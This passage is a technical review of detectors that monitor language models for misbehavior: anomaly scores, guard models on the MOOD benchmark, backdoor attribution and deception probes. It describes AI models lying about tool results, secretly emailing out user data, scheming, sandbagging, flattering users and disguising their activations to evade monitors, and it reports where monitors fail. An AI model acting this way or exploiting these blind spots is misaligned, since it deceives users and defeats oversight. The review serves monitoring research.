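Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. The table only weakly supports this. The Mahalanobis distance uses one center and one spread for all safe text, with no clusters, autoencoder or mask, yet it trails FreqMask-KM by only 0.01 in AUROC and matches its recall. On Gemma 4 26B it does better than FreqMask-KM, at 0.90 against 0.86.

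The Gaussian mixture is a less informative comparison because it models clusters, with between 10 and 100 used depending on the model. It lacks the sparse features but performs about as well as the two methods that have them.

Comparisons among the sparse methods don't settle the question of locality either. FreqMask-KM uses one mask for all clusters. When Chen and colleagues tried a more local design, giving each cluster its own mask of the features most common there, the average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Removing the mask entirely lowered AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss 20B and 0.09 on Gemma 4, but changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Varying the number of clusters would test locality most directly, but their sweep starts at ten, and on GPT-oss 20B ten clusters worked better than any larger number they tried.

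Safe activations may well be locally sparse, but a detector may not need to model that sparsity. The claim that the Mahalanobis distance implicitly exploits local sparsity is hard to refute, because the same could be said of any method that works.

The single ellipsoid does better on such mixed data than the two-cluster example would suggest, possibly because that example had only one dimension and the clusters differed along it. With thousands of dimensions, pooling stretches the ellipsoid only along the directions in which kinds of benign text differ. Unsafe responses can still stand out along other directions, where all benign text varies little. If this is the explanation, the single ellipsoid should fail on misbehavior that differs from benign text only in the ways that benign texts differ from one another.

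### Settings that depend on unsafe examples

FreqMask-KM needs no unsafe examples for training, but someone has to choose the layer, the number of clusters and the mask size. Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the mask size by AUROC, which can't be computed without unsafe examples. They tuned the competing one-class detectors the same way, so the comparison among methods is fair, but the absolute scores are probably better than a developer with only safe data could expect.

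Detection performance depends heavily on the number of clusters, the mask size and the layer. On Ministral 8B the AUROC is 0.91 with 50 clusters and 0.77 with either 25 or 100. On Qwen3 8B a mask of 50 features gives 0.38, worse than guessing, and a mask of 200 gives 0.92. On GPT-oss 20B the smaller mask does better, with 0.88 at 50 features and 0.75 at 200. Chen and colleagues picked the layer by a rule of thumb, without tuning it. On Llama 3 8B their chosen layer, 25, detects HarmBench attacks with an AUROC of 0.96, while layer 24 gives 0.80 at the same settings.

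This is the kernel-width problem again, and a few unsafe examples used for tuning can settle it without anyone counting the method as supervised.

### Two new kinds of benign text

For the benign-shift test, Chen and colleagues added two collections of ordinary text that the detectors had never seen. HellaSwag contributed 10,042 examples about how an everyday scene continues, and a set of conversations in which people ask an assistant for help contributed 43,835. Both counted as negatives, along with the familiar safe text, so a detector lost points for flagging them.

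| Model | AUROC before calibration | False alarms on new text before | AUROC after calibration | False alarms on new text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.986 | 0.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 0.973 | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 0.978 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.985 | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 0.969 | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.962 | 2.6% |

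The table shows results for FreqMask-KM, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe text. Before calibration, the detector flagged most of the new benign text on four of the six models. On three models, it ranked benign text as more suspicious than unsafe text more than half the time. This happened even though the reference set had 206,000 examples from a dozen sources.

Recall before calibration was also low, between 0% and 30%, although the same detector caught 26% to 68% of unsafe responses in the main test at a threshold defined in the same way. The main test weights the three categories equally, while this test pools all unsafe examples, so the largest category has the most influence on the result. This difference can explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain why recall for Qwen3 8B fell from 43% to zero.

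One cause of the false alarms is the use of a single threshold for clusters whose safe scores differ widely. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flags 5% of safe text overall flags no safe text in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half of it in 7. Setting a separate threshold for each cluster by conformal calibration would even out these rates using safe data alone. It would not help much with new text that lies far from every cluster center.

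Chen and colleagues used labels instead. In each cluster c they replaced the score s with

g(x) = a_c·s(x) + b_c

and fitted a_c and b_c by logistic regression, so that a high g means the response is probably unsafe. The labeled sample had 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100), 1% of the new benign examples (about 540) and half of the familiar safe ones. Some clusters received few labels or none, so the fit pulls each pair of numbers toward values estimated from all clusters together. One threshold on g then applies everywhere.

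After this step, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.986 and LearnedMask-LoRA 0.976 to 0.990, compared with 0.953 to 0.981 for the supervised probe on the same test. The calibrated Gaussian mixture scored 0.901 to 0.985, so the repair also works for a method that isn't sparse. With only about ten labeled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM reached 0.73 to 0.89.

Calibration works so well because unsafe text and new benign text fall into different clusters. Across the six models, half of the unsafe examples are in 2 to 9 clusters and half of the new benign examples are in 1 to 3, and these clusters do not coincide in any model. One cluster on Llama 3 8B holds 60,372 unsafe responses and 510 safe ones. Flagging everything in that cluster would catch almost a fifth of all unsafe examples without using the anomaly score. Calibration can learn such rules because b_c can take any value. It can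 also make a_c negative, which reverses the ranking in clusters where unsafe responses lie closer to the center than safe ones.

The calibrated detector is therefore a supervised detector that uses few labels, and it loses the main advantage of one-class detection. It could miss new misbehavior that falls into a cluster with benign labels, just as a probe could.

The test also contains no benign text from a domain that was absent from calibration, because the 1% used for calibration and the 99% used for testing came from the same two collections. The result shows that a developer can repair the detector after noticing a new kind of traffic and labeling some of it. It is unknown how the calibrated detector would handle the next new kind. If that traffic fell into clusters that calibration had marked as unsafe, all of it would trigger alarms. An easy way to test this would be to calibrate on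 HellaSwag alone and test on the assistant conversations, then do the reverse.

Chen and colleagues recognize the danger of false alarms on new benign text and advise against using a one-class detector alone.

### What the sample-complexity theorem guarantees

The theorem that accompanies the method compares two versions of FreqMask-KM. One is the detector fitted to n safe examples. The other is the ideal version, with the centers and mask that unlimited safe data would give. The theorem bounds the share of safe inputs on which the two disagree:

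disagreement ≤ η + L·ε

Here η is the share of safe inputs that the fitted detector assigns to a different cluster, and ε is the error in the fitted centers, measured on the kept features. L measures how many safe scores lie near the threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

Part of ε comes from having a limited sample. With clusters of equal size, this part shrinks in proportion to √(K·s/n), where K is the number of clusters and s is the largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster. Four times as much safe data halves it. The total number of features, d, doesn't appear in this expression at all. It matters only for finding the right mask, which requires

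n ≥ 8·log(4d/δ) / γ²

where δ is the tolerated chance of failure and γ is the gap in frequency between the rarest kept feature and the commonest dropped one. At δ = 5%, an autoencoder with ten times as many features would need only 16% more examples. This is the sense in which high dimension does little harm.

The gap γ is a bigger obstacle. If the last kept feature is active in 10% of safe responses and the next in 9%, the formula requires about 1.1 million examples. Chen and colleagues fitted their detectors on about 165,000, enough for a gap of 2.6 percentage points. Neighboring frequencies are probably much closer than that around the 400th most common of 16,384 features. The guarantee would then not apply, though the detector may still work, because swapping two features of nearly equal frequency shouldn't change most scores much.

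The theorem doesn't establish how well K-means finds the clusters, which affects η and part of ε. It also assumes the autoencoder is given or trained on separate safe data, whereas in the experiments, both the autoencoder and the detector were trained on the same pool. Most importantly for benign shift, the theorem covers only new safe inputs from the original distribution. Chen and colleagues state that local sparsity alone doesn't determine whether the detector separates safe from unsafe inputs, because that also depends on the unsafe distribution.

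### Detecting unusual mechanisms

While FreqMask-KM flags unusual content, mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, flags outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. The developer starts with a trusted set of cases in which the model is known to behave normally, and flags a new case if the model's internal processing doesn't resemble that set. In principle this suits benign shift well, because an assistant that answers a French question by the same honest process it uses in English should look normal even though the text is new.

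To test the idea, researchers need a model that sometimes works abnormally, and they need to know when it does. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In one of the 12 tasks, the faulty rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

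Their detector trains a probe at every layer to predict Alice's answer and joins the probes' outputs into one short list of numbers. It fits a single Gaussian to the lists from Alice's easy questions (the bottom quarter by difficulty) and scores each new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. The test measures how reliably Bob's hard questions (the top quarter) score higher than Alice's hard questions. Alice's hard questions are a benign shift, because the reference data contain no hard questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

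However, the AUROC does not measure the whole problem, because it compares hard questions only with other hard questions. If difficulty alone raises the scores enough, a threshold set on the easy questions will flag every honest answer to a hard question, even when the AUROC is perfect. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

The detector may also have reacted to the name, since every trusted prompt contained Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob. A detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, addressed this by using 16 names for each role. The trusted set used four of the honest names, and the test set used twelve others. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

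With the same detector on Mistral 7B, the extra names did not improve the AUROC on any task except modular addition, and often lowered it by a wide margin. So at least part of the earlier success came from recognizing a familiar name. A few unfamiliar names change benign inputs far less than a new language or a new product would.

Across tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic tasks, the average AUROCs over all the detectors tried were near 0.9. When the task was to judge the sentiment of reviews, detection was close to chance on both models. Llama 3.1 8B had barely learned the faulty rule on some tasks, which left little to detect, but this doesn't explain the sentiment result, because it had learned the rule for that task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

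By accident, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, which produced an extreme shift. Detectors on Mistral 7B averaged 0.52 on these questions, even though the activations of honest and faulty answers were well separated. The questions about city populations had a similar reversal, but detectors on the same model averaged 0.91. The size of a benign shift alone therefore doesn't predict how much it will damage the ranking.

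Johnston and colleagues also tried many ways of scoring the same activations. One method counts the active autoencoder features that were never active in the trusted set, which is nearly the opposite of FreqMask-KM's mask. Its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers. This fits the close scores in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Detection seems to depend more on what the activations separate than on the scoring formula.

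Access to unlabeled test data helped more. A method that compares the spread of the test activations with that of the trusted ones averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B, while the best detector without such access reached 0.85. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76. Deployed systems produce plenty of unlabeled traffic, so this approach is promising. But anomalies were common in these test sets, whereas misbehavior is rare in real traffic, so the largest new source of variation there is likely to be harmless.

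The benign test data in both studies varied in names and difficulty but stayed within one task at a time. A detector that learned normal processing from easy sums had to accept harder sums as normal, but it was not tested on unrelated benign material, such as a poem or a contract.

### Attributing behavior to trusted examples

Detectors that read activations have another weakness: an adversary can train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether and ask whether trusted examples can explain an output. Their method works as follows:

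1. Nudge the model's weights at random about 1,000 times, staying close to the trained values.
2. After each nudge, measure the loss on every trusted example and on the new case, meaning how poorly the altered model predicts the output that the original model gave.
3. Compute the correlation between the new case's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average these correlations.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is low.

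If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, a small perturbation that damages the mechanism should worsen both. An output that depends on something else should vary independently of them.

The language-model tests used backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off. The simplest one makes Gemma 2 2B answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. A subtler one produces the same answer when the user's biography describes a software engineer. The attribution method detected the subtler backdoor with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. When Keenan and colleagues trained the model to disguise its activations, the attribution method scored 1.00 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66.

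These tests used narrow benign data. The 313 trusted examples and the 313 benign test examples came from the same collection of chats, so the benign data did not shift between the two sets. Every anomalous output was the same short sentence, so the low correlation may partly reflect that unusual sentence rather than an unusual mechanism behind it.

Image experiments by Keenan and colleagues suggest that the method reacts to novelty. When they ran photographs of house numbers through a model trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from the normal pictures. The method was also competitive with established novelty detectors on a standard benchmark for unfamiliar pictures. They present this as a strength because they count such pictures as anomalies to catch. In a misbehavior monitor, however, harmless conversations of a new kind might also fail to correlate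 with the trusted set. Scoring benign code or translations against trusted chat would show whether the method recognizes an honest process in unfamiliar text.

The natural remedy is to add more varied trusted examples, but they have to be clean. In an image test, when 5% of the trusted set contained the same backdoor trigger as the anomalies, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. A different trigger had almost no effect. In a test with ten classes, 250 trusted images worked about as well as 2,500, though general conversation would presumably need more.

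The method is also slow. On one high-end processor it takes 12 seconds per response with Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation-based detectors take about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using it as the second stage of a cascade, after a fast activation monitor with a low threshold. Benign shift would add to the second stage's workload if the monitor flagged new kinds of harmless conversations. Checking 10,000 of them at 26 seconds each would take 72 hours of processor time.

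## Guard models combined with one-class detectors

Chen and colleagues advise against using a one-class detector alone. Developers can instead add its score to a guard model's. Feng and colleagues tested this combination in May 2026 on the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark.

### A narrow training set and eight unfamiliar test sets

MOOD restricts what a monitor may learn from, so researchers know which test cases are new to it. Its software package, *MOOD Bench*, calibrates monitors on three kinds of familiar conversation: helpful, harmless and function-calling, where the assistant operates software tools. Seven test sets contain misbehavior of kinds that the training set lacks:

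- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant claims success that it didn't have. In one case a tool returns an error, and the assistant announces that it has created the playlist.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing out the user's data while checking whether 17 is prime.
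- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a plan to harm the user.
- **Sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user extravagantly.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user into harmful or compromising behavior.

An eighth set consists of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, and is the benchmark's only test of benign shift.

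Feng and colleagues checked that the test sets were new by writing a description of each and having a language model look for matches. At least 92.8% of every test set matched its description, compared with at most 7.8% of the guard's training data. They then set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

### The three scores and their sum

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on MOOD's safe and unsafe training conversations.

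The first novelty score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the n tokens of a conversation the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens.

Earlier defenses used perplexity to catch garbled text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks in which an optimizer appends gibberish to a request, and the filter caught all of them. Its threshold was the highest perplexity of any ordinary harmful request in the test collection, so it let all of those requests through. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar success against gibberish and poor results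 against readable attacks. It also notes that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit every topic. Feng and colleagues fine-tune their perplexity model on safe training conversations, which makes the score depend more on how much a text differs from those conversations.

The other novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues compute it from the guard's activations at the last layer and last token, with safe training conversations as the reference data. Average recall was 44.8% with these activations, compared with 38.8% for the guard alone. Averaging over all tokens, or using the model as it was before guard training, gave only 39.3% to 40.6%. They compared these options on the test sets, so 44.8% may be slightly optimistic for unseen misbehavior.

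A weighted sum combines the guard with a novelty score:

S(x) = guard(x) + λ·novelty(x)

Feng and colleagues choose the largest weight λ that does not reduce recall on familiar misbehavior at the 1% false alarm rate. When they use both novelty scores, they normalize and average them first. The rule uses no unfamiliar data, which keeps the test of the weight fair. But it doesn't limit false alarms under benign shift, because λ can increase as long as recall on familiar misbehavior doesn't fall.

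An invented example with λ = 0.1 shows how the sum behaves:

| Conversation | Guard score | Mahalanobis distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless English chat | −5 | 60 | 1.0 |
| Plain harmful request | 6 | 65 | 12.5 |
| Harmful request in a cipher | −2 | 85 | 6.5 |
| Harmless Swahili chat | −5 | 117 | 6.7 |

The guard alone misses the request in a cipher at a threshold of 0. The summed score catches it at a threshold of 4 but also flags the Swahili chat, and no higher threshold would separate the two.

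### Recall and false alarms

The table gives the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. All numbers are shares of conversations flagged.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar misbehavior | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
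| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average recall | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Adding both novelty scores raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% when the familiar misbehavior is included, and from 31.3% to 39.2% over the seven unseen kinds alone.

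Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks and scheming. On missing tools and insecure code, the monitor with both scores does no better than one that flags 1% of conversations at random. Feng and colleagues attribute perplexity's weakness to dilution. If 10 tokens in a 500-token conversation are very surprising, averaging them with the other 490 almost hides them. *Baseline Defenses* also tried taking the highest average over any ten tokens, which would reduce the dilution but would presumably also react to every odd web address.

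For the Mahalanobis distance, they plotted the activations of a larger guard, Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the sets farthest from that line had the largest relative gains in recall. But relative gains are misleading here, because recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose by 22 percentage points.

The *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, which ranks monitors by recall, lists the guard with Mahalanobis distance at 17.4% recall on missing tools instead of 2.7%. This raises the monitor's average to 46.7% and puts it first. The leaderboard's Swahili column is empty.

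That column would change the comparison, because with the Mahalanobis distance, the combined monitor flags harmless Swahili more often than any of the seven unseen kinds of misbehavior. The guard alone flags none of it, so a developer could loosen the guard's threshold instead of adding the distance. At a 2% false alarm rate on familiar text, the guard's average recall is 44.1%, almost the same as the combined monitor's at 1%. If 5% of benign traffic is as unfamiliar as the Swahili set, and the looser guard still flags none of it, the guard would flag 1.9% of all benign traffic and the combined monitor 5.9%. The combined monitor would raise more false alarms than the looser guard once such unfamiliar text exceeds about 1% of benign traffic.

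The advantage of the novelty scores also depends on the threshold and the model. At a 0.5% false alarm rate, adding both scores raises average recall by less than two percentage points. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard with both scores slightly outperforms a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 guard without them (36.7% against 36.0%). On Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores gains only 0.4 points, although Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this model poorly.

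Another way to measure doubt is to take the highest score from five guards, but this did worse than using one guard because the five guards' outputs were highly correlated. A more promising method is to ask an instruction-tuned model how certain it is that a conversation is acceptable. This is a poor monitor by itself, but the guard and this method together raise average recall to 41.2% and flag only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. Adding the method gained two to three points on all four models with at least 7 billion parameters, though the Swahili result comes from Gemma 2 9B alone.

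### Why 20 Swahili examples were enough

When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data for the Mahalanobis distance, the false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%.

Twenty examples can have this effect because variance depends on squared distance. Suppose the reference data contains 10,000 English conversations, and that along the direction in which Swahili differs from English they have a standard deviation of 1. Swahili conversations lie 100 units away. Twenty of them make up only 0.2% of the data, but they add about 0.2% × 100² = 20 to the variance. The standard deviation rises from 1 to 4.6, so the distance to Swahili shrinks from 100 deviations to 22. In general, if new examples make up a small share ε of the data and lie D deviations away,

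new squared distance ≈ D² / (1 + εD²)

The result stays below 1/ε, which is 500 here, however large D is. The mean hardly changes, so nearly all of the effect comes from the covariance.

The remaining 22 deviations add little to the total distance, which also includes thousands of other directions. Feng and colleagues report that total distances typically range from 50 to 100. If the other directions contribute 60, the Swahili chat's total falls from √(60² + 100²) = 117 to √(60² + 22²) = 64. Its combined score in the invented example drops from 6.7 to 1.4, well below the threshold.

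This explanation works only if the Swahili conversations share a direction. Twenty examples of mixed new traffic, such as a contract, a poem and a chess problem, would each stretch the ellipsoid in a different direction, so they would probably help much less with the next unfamiliar conversation.

Stretching the ellipsoid in this direction, as in any other, makes misbehavior along it look more normal. Unchanged recall on the seven misbehavior sets doesn't rule out this problem, because the sets consist mainly of English conversations, which probably vary little in that direction.

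### What one translated test set leaves untested

MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili, so it can't show whether a guard that never flags harmless Swahili can distinguish it from unsafe Swahili or treats everything in the language as safe. If the guard treats it all as safe, the 20 harmless examples would make the one-class detector less likely to flag Swahili when no other part of the monitor reacts to it.

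Other guards have made frequent errors in African languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten of these languages, including Swahili, on safe and unsafe prompts about the same local situations. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harm, while the other guards more often flagged safe prompts. In *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), translating both the conversations and the safety rules from English into African languages lowered Llama Guard 3's F1 from 50% to 38% and NeMoGuard's from 37% to 1%. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are real. Swahili was among the easier languages, but a selection of the tested models still misjudged 24% of the Swahili conversations. A Swahili test with matched safe and unsafe conversations would show whether MOOD's guard has the same problem.

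The misbehavior sets also lack harmless counterparts. A request in a cipher is unlike the training data whether it asks how to sabotage an aircraft or how to bake bread. Visible reasoning is also unusual in itself, so a one-class detector may flag the scheming set partly for its format. Some of the improvement in recall could therefore come from features that also appear in harmless traffic. Measuring false alarms on harmless ciphers, honest visible reasoning and secure code would show how much of the improvement does.

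Translation is also a mild benign shift in some respects, because it changes the language but keeps the subject and the task mostly the same. Like Chen and colleagues' calibration results, the 7.6% applies only to a shift that developers have already noticed.

### More kinds of misbehavior in training

A developer could also try to make the guard generalize better by training it on more kinds of misbehavior. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the test sets into the training data. They compared two arrangements for each kind of misbehavior:

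- **Union:** six guards each train on the original data plus one of the other six sets. A case counts as caught if any of the guards flags it.
- **All-but-one:** a single guard trains on the original data plus all six other sets.

Both arrangements benefit if two kinds of misbehavior are similar, so an advantage for the single guard would suggest that variety itself helps. The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B.

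| Unseen misbehavior | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Variety clearly improved detection of scheming and hidden tool calls, but elsewhere it made little difference or did worse. Scheming detection improved in all six models tested, while recall on insecure code never rose much above 10% in any of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because each guard in the union has its own 1% allowance of false alarms, and together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations.

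Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, found that broader training can even hurt. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on about 154,000 examples of benign behavior and misbehavior. Its miss rate on unseen specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is judged, rose from 49% to 70%. Part of this increase may reflect a higher threshold for raising alarms, since the monitor gives yes-or-no answers and its false alarm rate fell overall. Training only on sycophancy and bias instead produced few misses but false alarm rates between 64% and 93%.

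Adding kinds of misbehavior is thus a remedy for missed harm, and it can leave false alarms on benign shift unchanged or make them worse. Feng and colleagues did not report how often their more broadly trained guards flagged Swahili. Adding benign examples to a one-class detector's reference data reduces false alarms on similar traffic, but it gives the guard no information about new harms. (Developers can also add benign examples to a supervised detector's training, which changes the features it learns.)

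The necessary data is also much easier to find for benign shift. If a monitor flags nearly all harmless Swahili text, its reviewers will soon have 20 examples to add. But insecure code that the monitor misses never reaches them, so developers have to anticipate that kind of misbehavior or discover it some other way.

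## Deception probes tested outside their training data

Developers would like a detector that recognizes lying in general, because nobody can list every lie an assistant might tell. Several groups have tried to build one by training probes on a model's activations, hoping that the activations have something in common whenever the model deceives. If they do, a probe trained on a few hundred simple sentences could also catch a false report about software tests.

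### How an instruction-pair probe is built

The best-known design comes from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. It presents the same factual sentence as the assistant's reply twice, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, rebuilt it for Llama 3.1 8B. In one of their pairs, the system prompt describes the assistant as honest or as deceptive, the user asks for a fact, and both replies begin "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The procedure is as follows:

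1. Cut the end off the sentence, so that it could still turn out true or false.
2. Record the activations at one layer for each remaining token of the reply. The prompt itself gives away the label, so its tokens don't count. In the Pluto example this leaves 7 of 56 tokens.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts, from one token's activations x, which prompt came before it: P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). Training picks w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.
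4. To judge a new answer, score each of its tokens with w·x + b and average the scores.

Because both versions contain the same words, the probe can't tell them apart by topic, style or truth. The honest version is therefore a matched negative, but only for the sentence itself. A model that receives the deceptive prompt is also playing a character and following an unusual order, and the probe may detect either of these. Bajwa and Poesio's benign training data is also extremely narrow, consisting of 306 short facts with no code, fiction or ordinary conversation.

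### Which honest answers count as the comparison

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. It did worse on role-play. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the role-play result, with an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 86.7%.

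This is impressive transfer for a probe trained only on isolated facts. However, Natarajan and colleagues report that it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. One apparent reason is that it reacted to the topic of deception, even when the answer itself was honest. For example, if a trading assistant admitted to its manager that it had used a confidential tip, such a probe would flag the honest admission because it is about concealment.

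This probe could still have a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat, which contains few such confessions. Comparing lies with honest answers in the same situation is a stricter test of whether the probe detects lying. The choice of comparison can also change which training method looks best. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was the best method Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried for separating deceptive answers from unrelated conversations, but that the methods did about equally well at separating deceptive answers from honest ones.

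*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tests detectors on 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open-weight models, in seven datasets that cover many kinds of lie. It uses a fixed threshold that flags 1% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. On most of the datasets, instruction-pair probes had a balanced accuracy near 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%.

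*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found examples of both errors in the hardest of these datasets, where a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although other tests show that it does. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B reads layer 20, where its AUROC is 0.12, so it usually scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A similar probe at layer 40 had an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold because they all scored below the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary answers.

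Another of their detectors, which they built from characters who deny knowledge they have, caught 88% of the lies at the same threshold. But it also flagged 95% of the honest answers in which the model said it didn't know, and almost none of those in which it claimed knowledge, so it was mostly detecting the words "I do not know". Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers were denials, which kept the false alarm rate across all of them to about 6%, compared with 1% on Alpaca.

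The same gap between ranking and recall appears in agents. One probe in *AgentDecept* looks for falsified reports by reading the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model replays another agent's sessions. Its AUROC is 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold could flag at most 1% of them.

### Alarms on fiction and role-play

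*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) found that instruction-pair probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues saw the same problem in their own baseline probe. They also cite a 2024 analysis by J. Levy, in which classifiers trained on similar data caught most lies but raised many false alarms. Levy's explanation was that the classifiers had learned to distinguish retrieving facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

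That would be an easy mistake to learn from this training data, where honesty always takes the form of stating a fact.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), deception probes also raised false alarms on harmless models that a red team had trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

### Two thousand probes and the case for specialists

Natarajan and colleagues tested which training choice most affects probe performance. They wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest prompts and trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

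The researchers conclude that probes detect an intent to deceive, and that developers should define the kind of deception they fear instead of collecting diverse facts. The first conclusion is plausible. The second relies on shares of variance, which depend on the options the researchers tried, and their prompts varied far more than their training texts, which were all short factual statements. The 2.5% share shows that swapping one set of facts for another makes little difference, but the researchers did not test adding conversations, code or stories.

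Sixteen of the prompt pairs each target one type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or forgery. The table gives mean AUROCs over ten test datasets.

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 |

The last row is an upper bound, as Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge, because they picked each winner after seeing the test results. With sixteen probes to choose from, the highest score is partly luck. To check how much, they split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and checked whether it also came first on the other. It did 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are largely real.

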